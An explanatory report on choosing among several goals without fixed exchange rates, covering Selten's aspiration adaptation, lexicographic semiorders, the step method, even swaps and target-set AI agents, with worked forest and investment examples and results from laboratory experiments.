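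Selten's *Experimente über dynamische Investitionsentscheidungen in einer stochastischen Umgebung*, a set of slides on investment experiments, gives the example of a financial institution that can invest in two kinds of project. The institution goes bankrupt if its losses exceed its own capital. In a crisis, many more projects default than usual, but its managers do not know how many. One goal variable they can choose is the highest pair of default rates, one for each kind of project, that the institution could survive.

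The riskier kind of project, which earns 25% if it does not default, is an example. Suppose the institution has 100 units of its own capital, borrows more at 3.5% interest, and invests everything in these projects. In normal periods, an average of 14% of them default. The figures below assume that a project that defaults pays back nothing.

| Amount borrowed | Highest default rate it can survive | Profit when 14% default |
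|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 7.5 |
| 50 | 72% | 9.5 |
| 100 | 59% | 11.5 |
| 200 | 45% | 15.5 |

For instance, if the institution borrows 100 units, it invests 200 and has to repay 103.5. The projects pay back 250 if none default. The institution needs 103.5 of this, or about 41%, to stay solvent, so it can survive a default rate of about 59%. More borrowing raises the profit in normal periods but lowers the default rate that would ruin the institution.

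The agent now has to trade off profit against safety, and it can adjust the targets for these two goals one at a time. If it wants to survive a default rate of 70%, it can borrow 50 but not 100. In the experimental environment, the riskier projects defaulted at an average rate of 61% in a crisis, so an institution that had borrowed 100 in this way would have gone bankrupt in an average crisis.

In his lecture, Selten argued that a target of this kind needs no probability judgements. The agent only has to sort events into those it takes into account and those it ignores, which he considered much easier than estimating a probability distribution. This is plausible, especially when the agent has never seen a crisis. But sorting events this way is still a rough judgement of how likely they are. Someone who plans for a default rate of 70% but not 95% presumably thinks 95% is too unlikely to plan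 for.

The agent also loses information if it does know the probabilities. A crisis with a 70% default rate might happen every ten years or every thousand, and how much profit is worth giving up to survive it seems to depend on which. If the agent sorts the crisis into the same class in both cases, it will set the same target and give up the same amount of profit. Selten also discussed treating the resources used to make a decision as goal variables. For example, the forest manager could set a target for the number of days she spends on planning.

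### Is consistency too hard to check?

Selten's general reason for rejecting utility functions was that, in his view, human beings cannot be Bayesian decision makers. Bayesian decision theory, in which agents maximise expected utility, requires their preferences and probability judgements to be consistent. He said that checking such judgements for consistency is an NP-complete problem, so nobody can do it in polynomial time.

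A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but nobody knows a method that finds a solution in polynomial time in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but they have not proved it. Selten's claim that the task cannot be done in polynomial time therefore goes beyond what mathematicians have proved.

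The difficulty of the check also depends on the judgements. If the manager states her preferences as a list of pairs, a computer can link each plan to the plans she likes less and follow the links to see if any form a cycle. For 1,000 plans there are 499,500 pairs, which a computer can handle easily. It can also easily check whether her preferences fit a constant exchange rate, since each preference only puts an upper or lower limit on w. The task becomes much larger when the options are combinations of features, since 30 features that can each be present or absent give over a billion options.

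Selten's claim is better founded for probability judgements. Suppose the manager is certain of hundreds of statements such as "the north stand has beetles, or the south stand does not, or the road is closed". Her judgements are consistent only if all these statements can be true at once. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, a standard example of an NP-complete problem. But this only shows that some sets of judgements are hard to check, while others, including most small ones, are easy.

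An agent's preferences can be consistent without her checking them, even when checking would be hard. If the manager ranks plans by a weighted sum, for example, her preferences are consistent because they all come from one formula. Selten's argument is strongest against someone who makes thousands of separate judgements and hopes that they fit together. For someone who starts with a formula, the more relevant question is how she found the weights.

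Selten's own agent may also face intractable problems. Suppose the forest has 100 stands of trees. Felling a stand brings in a certain income and destroys a certain number of nests. To find out whether a pair of targets is feasible, the forester has to work out whether felling some combination of stands would bring in enough income and leave enough nests. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which is also NP-complete. Selten assumes that the agent can find out whether its targets are feasible, and in his experiments a computer supplied the answers.

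An agent that can get such answers could also use them to maximise a utility function. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* points out that we can replace the search for the highest pay-off with a test of whether some plan exceeds a given pay-off. But repeating this test with different pay-offs also finds the highest one. If a plan's score is a whole number from 1 to 100, seven yes-or-no questions are enough, because each answer can halve the remaining range. Selten's procedure therefore has its clearest advantage when the agent has no score to maximise. If the agent has one, the difficulty of computing the best plan is a much weaker reason to use targets instead.

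### Removing plans that the agent does not choose

The runs in the forest show that the result depends on the starting point and the order of the steps. If both are fixed, the agent's choices are consistent in the sense that removing plans it does not choose never changes the result. The argument for this is this report's own, not Selten's.

Suppose the starting point, the urgency order and the retreat rule are fixed, though the order and the rule may depend on the current targets. Suppose also that lowering feasible targets leaves them feasible, which is true whenever a plan may exceed its targets. The agent ends with targets T and carries out plan P, which meets them. It then runs the procedure again without some or all of the other plans.

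- Any targets that were infeasible before are still infeasible, because the agent has fewer plans than before. It therefore retreats at least as far as it did the first time.
- The first feasible targets it reached by retreating were no higher than T on any goal, since it only raised targets after that. Plan P still meets them, so the agent stops retreating at the same point.
- Each raise that failed the first time fails again. Each raise that succeeded led to targets no higher than T, which P still meets, so it succeeds again.

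The agent takes the same steps and ends with the same targets T. In the first run, for example, suppose a storm leaves (3,40) as the only possible plan. The manager still moves from (1,20) to (2,20), (3,20), (3,30) and (3,40), because the plan (3,40) meets all these targets. If plans had to match their targets exactly, (2,20) would be infeasible and the path could change.

So adding a plan changes the manager's targets only if she carries out the new plan. If a new plan changed her targets but she carried out an old one, removing the new plan would change them back, which is impossible. A third option therefore can't change which of two others she chooses, though it sometimes does with people. An agent that maximises a utility function without ties is consistent in the same way.

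The result depends on the manager starting from the same targets each time. If she carries over last year's targets instead, plans that were available only last year can affect what she chooses now.

### Is urgency a hidden exchange rate?

An economist might suspect that the urgency order is in effect an exchange rate. In the first run, the manager ends at (3,40) although (2,60) was available. A manager with a constant exchange rate would choose this only if she valued an income step at 20 species or more. In the last run, she lowers her species target by 30 to keep her income target at level 4, which looks like a judgement that the income is worth more than those species.

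Whenever the urgency order is fixed and the starting targets are feasible, the agent considers only plans that meet all her starting targets. Among these, she ends up with the plan that gives her the most of her most urgent goal, using the next goal to break ties. This is a lexicographic preference with minimum requirements. If an economist always saw her start from (1,20), he could fit a utility function to her choices from the grid.

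However, her choices do not respond to the size of a loss as an exchange rate would require. Suppose disease spreads through the forest, so that it can keep only 20 species at income level 3. Moving from income level 2 to level 3 now means giving up 40 species instead of 20. Starting from (1,20) with income urgent, the manager still raises her income target to level 3 and ends at (3,20). A manager with an exchange rate of 22 species per income step would have chosen (3,40) before the disease and would choose (2,60) after it.

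A manager who adjusts her targets in order of urgency might respond to larger losses if that order could change with her targets. Even then, her choices could not always match those an exchange rate would give. Suppose the undominated plans are (2,60) and (3,40) in one forest, and (2,50) and (3,40) in another, where the first number is income steps and the second is species. At 15 species per income step, (2,60) scores 90, (3,40) scores 85 and (2,50) scores 80. A manager with this rate chooses (2,60) in the first forest and (3,40) in the second.

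Suppose Selten's agent starts from (2,40) in both forests. In each forest, it can raise income to reach (3,40) or species to reach (2,50). It has the same targets and would get the same answers about whether each move is feasible, so it makes the same first move in both. If it raises income, it ends at (3,40) in both. If it raises species, it ends at (2,60) in the first forest and (2,50) in the second. No urgency order gives the same pair of choices as the exchange rate, because the agent must choose a direction before it knows how far it can go.

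The size of the steps can resemble an exchange rate. Suppose a manager starts from (1,10) and raises her targets in turn, beginning with species. With steps of 10 species, she moves through (1,20), (2,20), (2,30) and (3,30) to (3,40). With steps of 50 species, she moves to (1,60) and then to (2,60). The larger steps lead her to a plan with more species, as a lower w might have done. But the step sizes only determine how fast the two targets rise relative to each other. They don't determine how much income would make up for the loss of a species.

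The manager may still judge trade-offs when she sets up the procedure. Suppose she treats species as urgent up to 60, rather than 50 or 70. She might choose 60 because that many species are enough for the forest to recover from a bad winter, which has nothing to do with income. Or she might think that beyond 60, a few more species are not worth the money. In the second case she has roughly compared the two goals, but only once, and she has not had to turn the comparison into a rate that applies everywhere.

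## What other procedures decide without a full set of exchange rates?

Aspiration adaptation is one of several procedures for choosing without knowing how much gain on each goal makes up for a loss on another. Psychologists, operations researchers, decision analysts and AI researchers have developed others, which differ in how much the agent has to know about its trade-offs.

### Ignoring small differences

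Suppose the forest manager cares most about income, but her timber forecasts are often wrong by 10,000 euros. She could compare two plans as follows:

1. If their incomes differ by more than 10,000 euros, choose the plan with the higher income.
2. Otherwise, choose the plan with more species.

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied this rule, which he called a lexicographic semiorder. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives the example of an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants, but chooses the more experienced one if their test scores are within three points of each other. The agent needs only an order of importance and a threshold, but its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose there are three plans for another forest.

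| Plan | Income in euros | Species |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 60 |
| B | 28,000 | 50 |
| C | 36,000 | 40 |

A and B differ by only 8,000 euros, so the manager chooses A for its extra species. She chooses B over C for the same reason. But C earns 16,000 euros more than A, so she chooses C over A. If she compares two of the plans and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins.

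She could avoid the cycle by comparing all three plans at once. She would discard any plan that earns over 10,000 euros less than another, which removes A, and then choose B because it has more species than C. But if C became unavailable, she would switch from B to A, even though she wouldn't have chosen C. Selten's agent can't switch in this way if it always starts from the same targets.

The threshold also makes her choices change abruptly, in a way that no constant exchange rate between euros and species can match. She prefers A to a plan with 30,000 euros and 59 species, but she would give up A for one with 30,001 euros and a single species.

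Tversky thought people make such choices outside the laboratory too. He describes a buyer who plans to get the simplest model of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, a radio, power brakes and other extras, and each seems worth its small added cost. The buyer ends up with a $2,593 car, and may then prefer the simple one because the extras together are not worth $504 to him.

### Weighing every difference

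An agent can have cyclic preferences even if it ignores nothing. Tversky also considered an agent that compares two options goal by goal, decides how much each difference matters, and adds up the results. In this additive difference model,

x ≽ y exactly when φ₁(d₁) + φ₂(d₂) + … + φₙ(dₙ) ≥ 0.

Here dᵢ is how much better x is than y on goal i (negative if x is worse), and φᵢ converts this difference into points. A larger advantage always adds more points, and a disadvantage subtracts as many points as an equal advantage would add.

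Suppose the manager awards ten points for each extra species and, for extra income, the square of the difference in thousands of euros. A beats B with 100 points for species against 64 for income, and B beats C by the same margin. But C beats A, because C gets 256 points for earning 16,000 euros more and A gets 200 for its 20 extra species. This is the same cycle as before, even though she counted every difference in income.

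Tversky proved that with three or more goals, such preferences are always transitive only if each φᵢ multiplies the difference by a constant. The agent then has an additive utility function. With two goals, φ₁ and φ₂ can also be curved, as long as they have the same shape after rescaling the differences on one goal.

### Do people have cyclic preferences?

Tversky made five gambles to look for cycles. The first gave a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00. Each later gamble had a chance 1 in 24 higher and a prize 25 cents lower than the one before, so the last gave an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as black sectors on a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to see. He expected some people to choose the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series, and the better chance when they were far apart.

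He tried this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and invited back the eight whose choices fitted the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices, and the cycles were significant for five by his statistical test.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky again selected the students who fitted the pattern, 15 this time, and designed applicants to suit their estimated thresholds. About 31% of triples were cyclic. He calculated that transitive preferences with random variation would produce 20%, and the threshold rule 30%. None of the students had noticed their cycles, and one who was shown his own said "I must have made a mistake somewhere".

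Other researchers questioned the statistics. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, point out that the analysis did not allow each participant a different true order of preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitivity is lacking. One reason is that a person's ranking may change from one occasion to the next. Suppose someone ranks three plans in the order ABC a third of the time, BCA a third of the time and CAB the rest. She chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, even though her ranking is transitive at every moment.

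A stricter test can exclude this explanation. One of the eight gamblers always chose the $4.25 gamble over the $4.00 one, and chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.25 one 60% of the time. If this person's ranking had been transitive on every occasion, they would have chosen the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one at least 60% of the time, but they did so only 25% of the time.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed the gambling experiment and four replications. Three of the original eight participants had significant cycles in their majority choices, and a changing but transitive ranking was a poor fit for two of those three. Across the five studies, 90 people had detailed data, and the evidence favoured a model with cyclic majority choices for 41 of them. Among those 41, a model that weighs all differences did better than a threshold model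 for 31 people, and the threshold model did better for only four.

These figures don't measure how common cycles are in ordinary life, because the gambles were designed to produce them and two of the studies followed up only people who had already shown the pattern. In four new studies, Birnbaum (2010) found that most people combine attributes and very few show the cycles that this type of rule predicts. Some people probably do have cyclic preferences, but the threshold rule describes most people's choices poorly.

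Tversky doubted that such behaviour is necessarily irrational. Comparing two salaries is easier than comparing a salary with a climate, and a quick method may usually give the same answer as a careful one. He designed his gambles to produce cases where the answers differ. This defence is reasonable when nobody is selecting the options to exploit the agent, but it assumes that the agent has true preferences for the quick method to approximate.

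### Relaxing one goal at a time

The step method, or STEM, is a way for a person and a computer to search for a compromise together. Benayoun, de Montgolfier and Tergny (1971), in *Linear programming with multiple objective functions*, proposed it for planning problems in which every goal is a weighted sum of quantities the planner controls. Earlier methods required the planner to weight the goals in advance. In the step method, she instead responds to one proposal after another:

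1. The computer finds the best possible value of each goal on its own.
2. It proposes the plan that comes closest to all these values, judged by the plan's largest weighted shortfall.
3. If the planner is satisfied with every goal, she accepts the plan. Otherwise she names a goal that is good enough and the most she would give up on it.
4. The computer excludes plans that give up more than this or that make any other goal worse. It then ignores shortfalls on the named goal and returns to step 2.

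In the original forest, no plan achieves both of the best values, income level 4 and 70 species. The computer calculates its weights from how much each goal varies. The table uses a simple version that expresses each shortfall as a percentage of the distance between the best and worst undominated plans on that goal.

| Plan | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on species | Larger shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
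| (1,70) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| (2,60) | 67% | 17% | 67% |
| (3,40) | 33% | 50% | **50%** |
| (4,10) | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The computer proposes (3,40). The manager finds the income good enough but wants more species, and she is willing to give up one income level. The computer then proposes (2,60), which she accepts. If she had been willing to give up two levels, it would have proposed (1,70).

She never states an exchange rate, but the computer's weights influence where she starts. If income shortfalls counted half as much, the first proposal would have been (2,60). She also has to say how much she would give up before she knows what she will get for it. *An Interactive Procedure to Solve Multi-Objective Decision-Making Problem* (Roostaee, Izadikhah and Hosseinzadeh Lotfi, 2012) uses a modified version of the method, and in one of its examples the planner offers up to 2 units of one goal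 and gains 4 units of the other. She might have offered less for a gain of 1 unit.

The method can also end without an answer. If the planner finds every goal unsatisfactory, or is unwilling to give up anything, she has to use another method. Roostaee and colleagues add that with more than two goals, a better compromise may exist even if the planner rejects the last proposal. Her satisfaction depends on which plans she has seen, and she may need to relax several goals together.

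Benayoun and colleagues thought the decision-maker would learn how important each goal is by responding to the proposals, which would suit someone who starts without exchange rates. Khammash (1972), in *Handling Multiple Objectives in Macroeconomic Linear Programming Models (MOLP)*, considered using the method for a model of the Nigerian economy with eight objectives, such as raising consumption and reducing imports, because weighting them in advance would require difficult value judgements. Data for the full model were lacking, so the plan was to test the computer program on a small hypothetical economy.

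### Cancelling goals with even swaps

Tversky noted that people simplify decisions by cancelling differences that are about equal. Someone choosing between two houses may feel that the better style of one makes up for the better location of the other, and then only has to decide whether the larger house is worth its higher price. In 1998 John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa published a systematic version of this idea, called even swaps.

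The decision-maker lists how well each option does on each goal and crosses out dominated options. To make a swap, she then imagines changing one option's level on some goal to match another option's, and works out what change on a second goal would leave the imagined option exactly as good as the real one. Once all the options are equal on a goal, she can ignore that goal. She repeats this until one option dominates the rest or only one goal is left.

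Suppose income level 1 in the original forest is 10,000 euros, so that (2,60) earns 20,000 and (3,40) earns 30,000. The manager asks herself how much income she would give up to raise (3,40) to 60 species. If her answer is 13,000 euros, then (3,40) is as good to her as an imaginary plan with 17,000 euros and 60 species. Since the imaginary plan and (2,60) both have 60 species, she can compare them on income alone and choose (2,60), which earns 3,000 euros more.

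She only has to value one change, from 40 to 60 species at an income of about 30,000 euros. She doesn't need to know what 20 more species would be worth in a forest that earned less or had fewer birds. Her estimate doesn't have to be exact either, because any amount above 10,000 euros leads to the same choice.

The number of swaps grows quickly, however. With five options and four goals, she may need four swaps for each of three goals, or twelve, although she can often skip some by dropping dominated options. An additive model needs only three exchange rates for four goals, plus a score for each level of each goal. Even swaps are therefore most useful when there are few options.

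A swap relies on an indifference question, and people's answers to such questions can depend on the wording. If different wording led the manager to value the same 20 species at 8,000 euros, the imaginary plan would earn 22,000 euros and she would choose (3,40). Inconsistent answers could also produce a cycle among three or more plans.

A further problem arises if a manager has a preference gap and accepts any rate from 15 to 25 species per income level. To her, 20 species are then worth between 8,000 and about 13,300 euros. The imaginary plan therefore earns between about 16,700 and 22,000 euros, and she cannot say whether this is more than 20,000. Even swaps reduce the number of trade-offs she has to judge, but they do not help if she cannot judge a trade-off that the decision depends on.

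### AI agents that aim for a target set

In AI research, designers usually give an agent a single reward to maximise. If the reward leaves out something important, the agent may take extreme actions that score well but nobody wanted. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) describes an agent that instead keeps several totals within a target set.

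The user chooses what to measure, such as timber felled and nests lost, and specifies which combinations of totals are acceptable on average. These combinations must form a convex set, meaning that any average of two of them is also acceptable. The agent has a model of its environment that gives the probability of each result of each action, so it can work out which average totals are still achievable.

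The agent then passes the target from one step to the next:

1. It gives each action it might take a target of its own, which must be achievable after that action. It chooses the probabilities of the actions so that the average of their targets, weighted by these probabilities, stays inside the current target.
2. It picks an action at random with these probabilities and observes the result.
3. It sets a new target for the remaining steps. For each possible result, add the new target to what the agent gains in this step alone. The average of these sums, weighted by the probabilities of the results, must stay inside the action's target.

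Suppose a program manages a forest for two seasons and should fell between 2.0 and 2.4 loads of timber in total, on average. It fells one load in the first season. There is then a 50% chance that a storm brings down another load, which counts toward the total. In the second season, the program can fell up to two loads. The average total before the second season is 1.5 loads, so the second season has to add between 0.5 and 0.9 loads on average.

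| Target for the second season | Total without a storm | Total with a storm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 in either case | 1.5 to 1.9 | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| 1.0 to 1.4 without a storm, 0 to 0.4 with one | 2.0 to 2.4 | 2.0 to 2.4 |

Both rows meet the requirement, although in the first row the total misses the original target whatever the weather. Dima and colleagues' method for setting new targets leads to the first row. They prove that the average total stays inside the target set if the agent's model is correct, the environment is finite and never returns to an earlier state, and the target was achievable at the start. They do not guarantee the result of any single run, but suggest that the agent could prefer actions that reduce the variation between runs.

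Some combinations of targets also require the agent to randomise. No plan in the original forest gives an income level of at least 2.5 and at least 50 species, but tossing a coin between (2,60) and (3,40) does so on average. This may be fine for a company with a hundred forests, but a manager with one forest would still miss one of her two targets.

Calculating exactly which totals are achievable can be hard, so the agent uses an approximation. For two measures, it finds three ways of acting whose average totals form a triangle, then shifts and shrinks its targets to keep them inside the triangle. The method uses maximisation to find these three ways of acting and to set the probabilities of actions, but the agent does not maximise any of the measures or a weighted sum of them. This leaves it some freedom in choosing actions, which Dima and colleagues suggest using for safety, for example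 by favouring actions close to what a human would do.

The agent needs no exchange rates, although users can build them into the target set. In one of the paper's examples, the agent should buy ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, for at most one euro each. One more apple then makes up for one fewer orange. Unlike Selten's agent, this agent has no rule for lowering a target that was impossible from the start, so the user would have to decide which goal to relax.

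Dima and colleagues published a slightly corrected version in February 2025. They report preliminary experiments in which an agent with a single measure learned what it needed by trial and error instead of from a complete model. They left learning with several measures to future work.

### Exchange rates and cycles

The table compares the four procedures by the exchange rates a person has to supply and by whether the resulting choices can form a cycle.

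| Procedure | Exchange rates needed | Can choices form a cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic semiorder | None, only an order of goals and a threshold | Yes, when the agent compares options in pairs |
| Step method | None, only a limit on each concession | Only if the planner can take back a concession in a later round |
| Even swaps | Local ones, one for each swap | Only if the answers are inconsistent |
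| Target sets | None, unless the user builds them into the set | No, because the agent does not compare options in pairs, though it may choose differently each time |

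## Do people adjust goals this way, and does it serve them?

Selten wanted his theory both to describe how people decide and to help them decide. The description is hard to test because people rarely write down their goals and targets, so he and his colleagues had participants enter both into a computer.

*Dealing with Dynamic Decision Problems when Knowledge of the Environment Is Limited* (Selten, Pittnauer and Hohnisch, 2012) reports an experiment in which 63 people ran a simulated monopoly for 50 periods. Participants knew which variables affected which others, in what direction and where there were delays, but not by how much. They chose goal variables from a list that included profit, quality, brand awareness and unit cost, or built new ones by combining these arithmetically, and set a target for each. The computer had the exact equations, so it could tell them whether the firm could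 meet all the targets in the current period and whether it could do better. Participants could change their goals and targets as often as they liked before moving to the next period.

In his lecture, Selten reported that 92% of the goal systems in force at the end of a period contained more than one goal. In a second experiment, about investment, the figure was 91%. So people used several goals when the software let them choose. But their pay depended on total profit, so goals such as quality were only a means to profit, whereas the forest manager may value birds for their own sake. The experiments are therefore good evidence about goals whose exchange rates people cannot compute, but much weaker evidence about goals that have no exchange rate.

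### Do people change one target at a time?

Selten and his colleagues tested three predictions about participants with several goals:

1. If the targets are feasible and the firm could do better, the participant raises exactly one of them.
2. If the targets are infeasible, the participant lowers exactly one of them.
3. If the targets are feasible and the firm could not do better, the participant carries out the plan and moves to the next period.

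A high hit rate would mean little if the predictions allowed almost any behaviour, so Selten subtracted from it the "area", the share of possible changes that a prediction allows. With two goals, each target can rise, fall or stay the same, which gives nine combinations. Two of these raise one target and leave the other alone, so the area of the first prediction is about 22%. Someone who picked combinations at random would be right 22% of the time and score zero. With three goals, the area is 3 out of 27, or 11%.

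Selten and colleagues found strong agreement with the theory's basic principles in the monopoly. Selten gave these averages for the investment experiment in his slides:

| Current targets | Predicted response | Hit rate | Area | Hit rate minus area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible, can be improved | Raise exactly one | 80.0% | 13.1% | 66.9 points |
| Infeasible | Lower exactly one | 77.4% | 13.1% | 64.3 points |
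| Feasible, cannot be improved | Move to the next period | 85.9% | 6.2% | 79.7 points |

Participants changed one target at a time far more often than they would have by chance. However, the software made this easy. When the targets left room for improvement, a participant in the investment experiment could pick one variable and ask the computer for its best possible value. Anyone who then made that value the new target would confirm the first prediction. Selten stressed that participants were free to deviate. They could have changed several targets at once, so the predictions could have failed. But we don't know how people would set targets without this tool.

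The three predictions also leave out the urgency order and the retreat variable. A participant with an exchange rate in mind might also change one target at a time, because that makes the effect of each change easier to see. A sharper test would vary the size of the loss, which made no difference to Selten's agent in the diseased forest. If participants raised a target when the loss to another goal was small but not when it was large, they would be weighing the goals against each other.

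### Which participants earned more?

Selten called a goal system adequate if it let the participant control current profit, quality and brand awareness. All three matter because a firm can raise current profit by neglecting quality or advertising, but it loses sales later. Participants who used adequate goal systems in more periods tended to earn more. The most successful participant used an adequate system in every period and earned over 94% of the highest attainable profit, which the researchers calculated from the exact equations. The least successful used one in few or no periods.

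The result of over 94% shows that someone can come close to the optimum by controlling a few short-term targets, without knowing the equations. But it was the best result in the sample, and the participant also had to recognise which variables mattered. The theory explains how to adjust targets once an agent has chosen its goals, but a manager who left brand awareness off her list could adjust the other targets perfectly and still do badly.

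Participants who kept the same goals also did better. In a 2008 summary of results from the same kind of market, Selten reported that participants with at least median success changed their goal variables less often than the rest. Goal persistence, which measures how strongly someone tends to stick to the current goal system, had a strong positive correlation with success. The 2012 paper also found a positive correlation between the two.

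Persistence could well cause success in this market. Investment in quality pays off after a delay, so a participant who gives up on it after two periods pays for it but misses much of the benefit. But success could also cause persistence, because a participant whose profits are growing has little reason to look for new goals. Or a good understanding of the market could cause both. Researchers could separate these explanations by assigning goals to participants and letting only some participants change them.

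Many participants reached what Selten called a nearly stationary situation, in which their targets hardly changed for several periods. These participants tended to earn more and keep their goals longer than the others. Some then looked for a more profitable resting point, which Selten's agent never does. A forest manager would be doing the same if, having reached (3,40), she lowered her income target, although she could meet it, to find out whether she preferred (2,60).

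These participants could compare two resting points by the profit each produced, whereas the forest manager has no such number. The participants' behaviour suggests that some people adjust separate targets while they explore, but compare the results on a common scale if one is available.

Few people seem to make this comparison systematically. *Observing the creation of new knowledge in the economics laboratory* (Pittnauer and Hohnisch, 2023) used another business simulation, in which participants could approach the best policy by comparing several steady states. According to *Publications*, the researchers' online list of joint papers, about half of the participants produced several steady states, but only a small portion learned the full procedure from them. Very high payments did not increase that portion. An agent that stops at the first steady state may therefore miss a much better one,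 and people often fail to correct this even with a measure of success and a strong incentive.

### Risk-taking while nothing goes wrong

In the investment experiment, 136 economics students from Berlin and Kiel each spent up to 60 periods running a financial institution like the one in the earlier borrowing example. They could invest in the riskier projects from that example or in a safer kind returning 11%. Participants knew that at least one crisis was very likely and that more than two were rather unlikely. They could estimate normal default rates from experience but could not learn the crisis rates until a crisis came. A participant whose institution went bankrupt had to stop and kept only a quarter of the profit earned by then.

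Half of the students chose goals and set targets, such as for profit or the highest default rates the institution could survive. The other half directly entered the amounts to borrow and invest.

Selten measured risk exposure by the profit an institution could expect if a crisis struck. In the borrowing example, an institution has 100 units of its own capital. If it borrows 50, it can expect to lose about 79 in a crisis and stay solvent. If it borrows 100, it can expect to lose 106, which is more than its capital. Borrowing the extra 50 adds only 2 units to average profit in normal periods, but a participant sees that gain repeatedly without seeing the danger.

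Participants who entered amounts directly tended to increase their risk until the first crisis, while those who set targets kept their average exposure roughly level. The difference was statistically significant. Selten's explanation is that people who act directly learn from recent results, and a run of good results encourages them to take more risk even though it contains no information about crises. People who have to set a target for a crisis are more likely to notice that they have learned nothing new about one.

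However, a constant level of risk can still be too high. In the group with targets, 51% went bankrupt, compared with 44% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Among the survivors, the amounts on which pay was based averaged 347.6 with targets and 258.2 without. This comparison is hard to interpret because it leaves out those who went bankrupt. If targets had led people to take large risks from the start, more of them might have gone bankrupt while the lucky survivors earned more. When everyone is included, the averages were 188.6 with targets and 167.8 without, an advantage of about 12%, though according to the slides, standard statistical tests do not apply to this difference.

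Within the group that set targets, solvent participants followed the three predictions more closely than insolvent ones. Participants who followed the predictions more closely also tended to be paid more, though the rank correlation was only 0.24. Selten took this as support for using the theory as advice, but careful people might adjust their targets in an orderly way and also avoid bankruptcy for other reasons.

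*Designing for Deliberative Goal-Based Decision Making in Environments with Rare Adverse Events* (Hohnisch, Pittnauer and colleagues, 2016) reports a version in which participants had to set targets on three goals that the researchers had chosen, while a comparison group again allocated resources directly. Setting targets improved performance and weakened, or may have removed, the rise in risk-taking.

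The researchers had two reasons to expect a stable balance between safety and profit. First, in Selten's theory of aspiration adaptation, the agent never lowers a feasible safety target to gain profit. Second, psychologists had found that thoughts about a goal become less active once a person has reached it, which may leave more attention for the remaining goals.

Presetting the goals may have helped, because participants then couldn't leave out safety. When participants chose their own goals, 19 of the 68 at some point set a target only for profit, calculated at default rates they picked themselves.

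*Publications* stresses that the format gave no hint about the best policy and that participants could have worked out everything it showed them with elementary algebra. But most people would not calculate in their heads which default rates an institution could survive, and the format did this for them, so the benefit might come partly from seeing such figures. Researchers could test this by showing the same figures to people who allocate resources directly, without setting targets.

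### Lowering a target or changing the plan

When Selten's agent cannot meet its targets, it lowers one of them. A person might instead look for a better plan, as Simon thought a persistent agent would, or decide that the existing plan will turn out better than they first expected. In *Satisficing in sales competition*, Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2009) studied which of these three things people do.

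They had 128 students act as sellers in pairs, with new partners in every period. The students made separate decisions for weak, medium and strong demand. In each case they chose a quantity to sell, predicted the other seller's quantity, and stated a profit that would satisfy them. The expected profit was

own quantity × (D − own quantity − predicted quantity of the other seller),

where D was 12, 24 or 48, depending on demand.

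Suppose a seller facing medium demand plans to sell 4 units and expects her rival to sell 8. Her expected profit is 4 × 12 = 48, but she wants 60. She could lower her target to 48. She could sell 6 units, which would give her 6 × 10 = 60. Or she could predict that her rival will sell only 5, which would give her 4 × 15 = 60.

In the first twelve periods, the computer let participants continue only once they could expect to reach all three profit targets. At the first attempt, 1,044 of 4,608 targets were too high. In these cases, participants changed the target 66% of the time, their own quantity about 17% of the time, and their prediction about 17% of the time. The researchers suggest that lowering a target is easier than rethinking the market to find a better quantity. Participants also had no reason to change their predictions, since they learned nothing new about the other seller within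 a period.

The payment rule gave participants another reason to lower their targets. Half of the time, they were paid the amount of a target they had stated if their actual profit reached it, so lower targets were safer. Among participants with achievable targets, 70% aimed below their expected profit at all three levels of demand. But Güth and his colleagues found similar behavior in a market with three sellers, where participants could state several predictions and had less need to play safe. Participants again mainly revised their targets, and about 77% set at least one target below the profit they could have expected.

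In the next twelve periods, participants could ignore the computer's warnings. More than 60% still had achievable targets at every level of demand in each period, which Berninghaus and colleagues take as evidence that most people voluntarily decide this way. Yet when the computer reported that targets were out of reach, participants revised something in only 150 of 1,368 cases. In an earlier experiment on investment portfolios, people also took up the approach when they had to plan for two possible states of the world, but were less likely to when there were three. This is a concern because Selten meant his theory for complex problems. In his own experiments, the computer handled much of the complexity.

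The three profit targets in the duopoly are all for the same goal under different conditions. The experiment therefore shows that people often prefer lowering a target to changing their plan, but it doesn't show which of several goals they would give up first.

Another duopoly experiment found less support for the role of aspirations. In *Quasi-Rational R&D Behavior in an Environment with Fundamental Uncertainty*, Dimmig and Erlei (2012) had 80 students search for better products by trying combinations of two numbers. Each try cost 500 points, and the students knew almost nothing about which combinations would work. Dimmig and Erlei expected a firm that earned less than its rival to be dissatisfied and search more. Only past success in research had a significant effect on further research in both treatments and across statistical models. But they did not ask participants for their targets.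 If a student compared her profit with last period's instead of her rival's, their measure would not detect this.

### Conflicting goals in firms

A firm often learns whether a target was realistic only after trying to meet it. In *Aspiration Adaptation*, Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph studied how targets change after such attempts. Teams of MBA students each ran a battery manufacturer in a simulation covering up to eight years. They set sales targets for an established type of battery and a newer one, and divided research spending between the two types.

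The researchers compared four models. The oldest comes from Richard Cyert and James March's 1963 book on how firms behave:

new target = a₁ × old target + a₂ × own result + a₃ × result of comparable firms,

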